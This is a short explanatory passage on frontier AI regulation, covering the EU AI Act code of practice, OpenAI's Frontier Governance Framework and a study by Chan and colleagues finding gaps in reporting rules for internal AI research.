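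In the European Union, companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI's public summary for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers how the company assesses and reduces large-scale risks and protects its models from attack. Chan and colleagues considered the European code, the California act and New York's RAISE Act, which doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. They conclude that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify which measurements companies must report.
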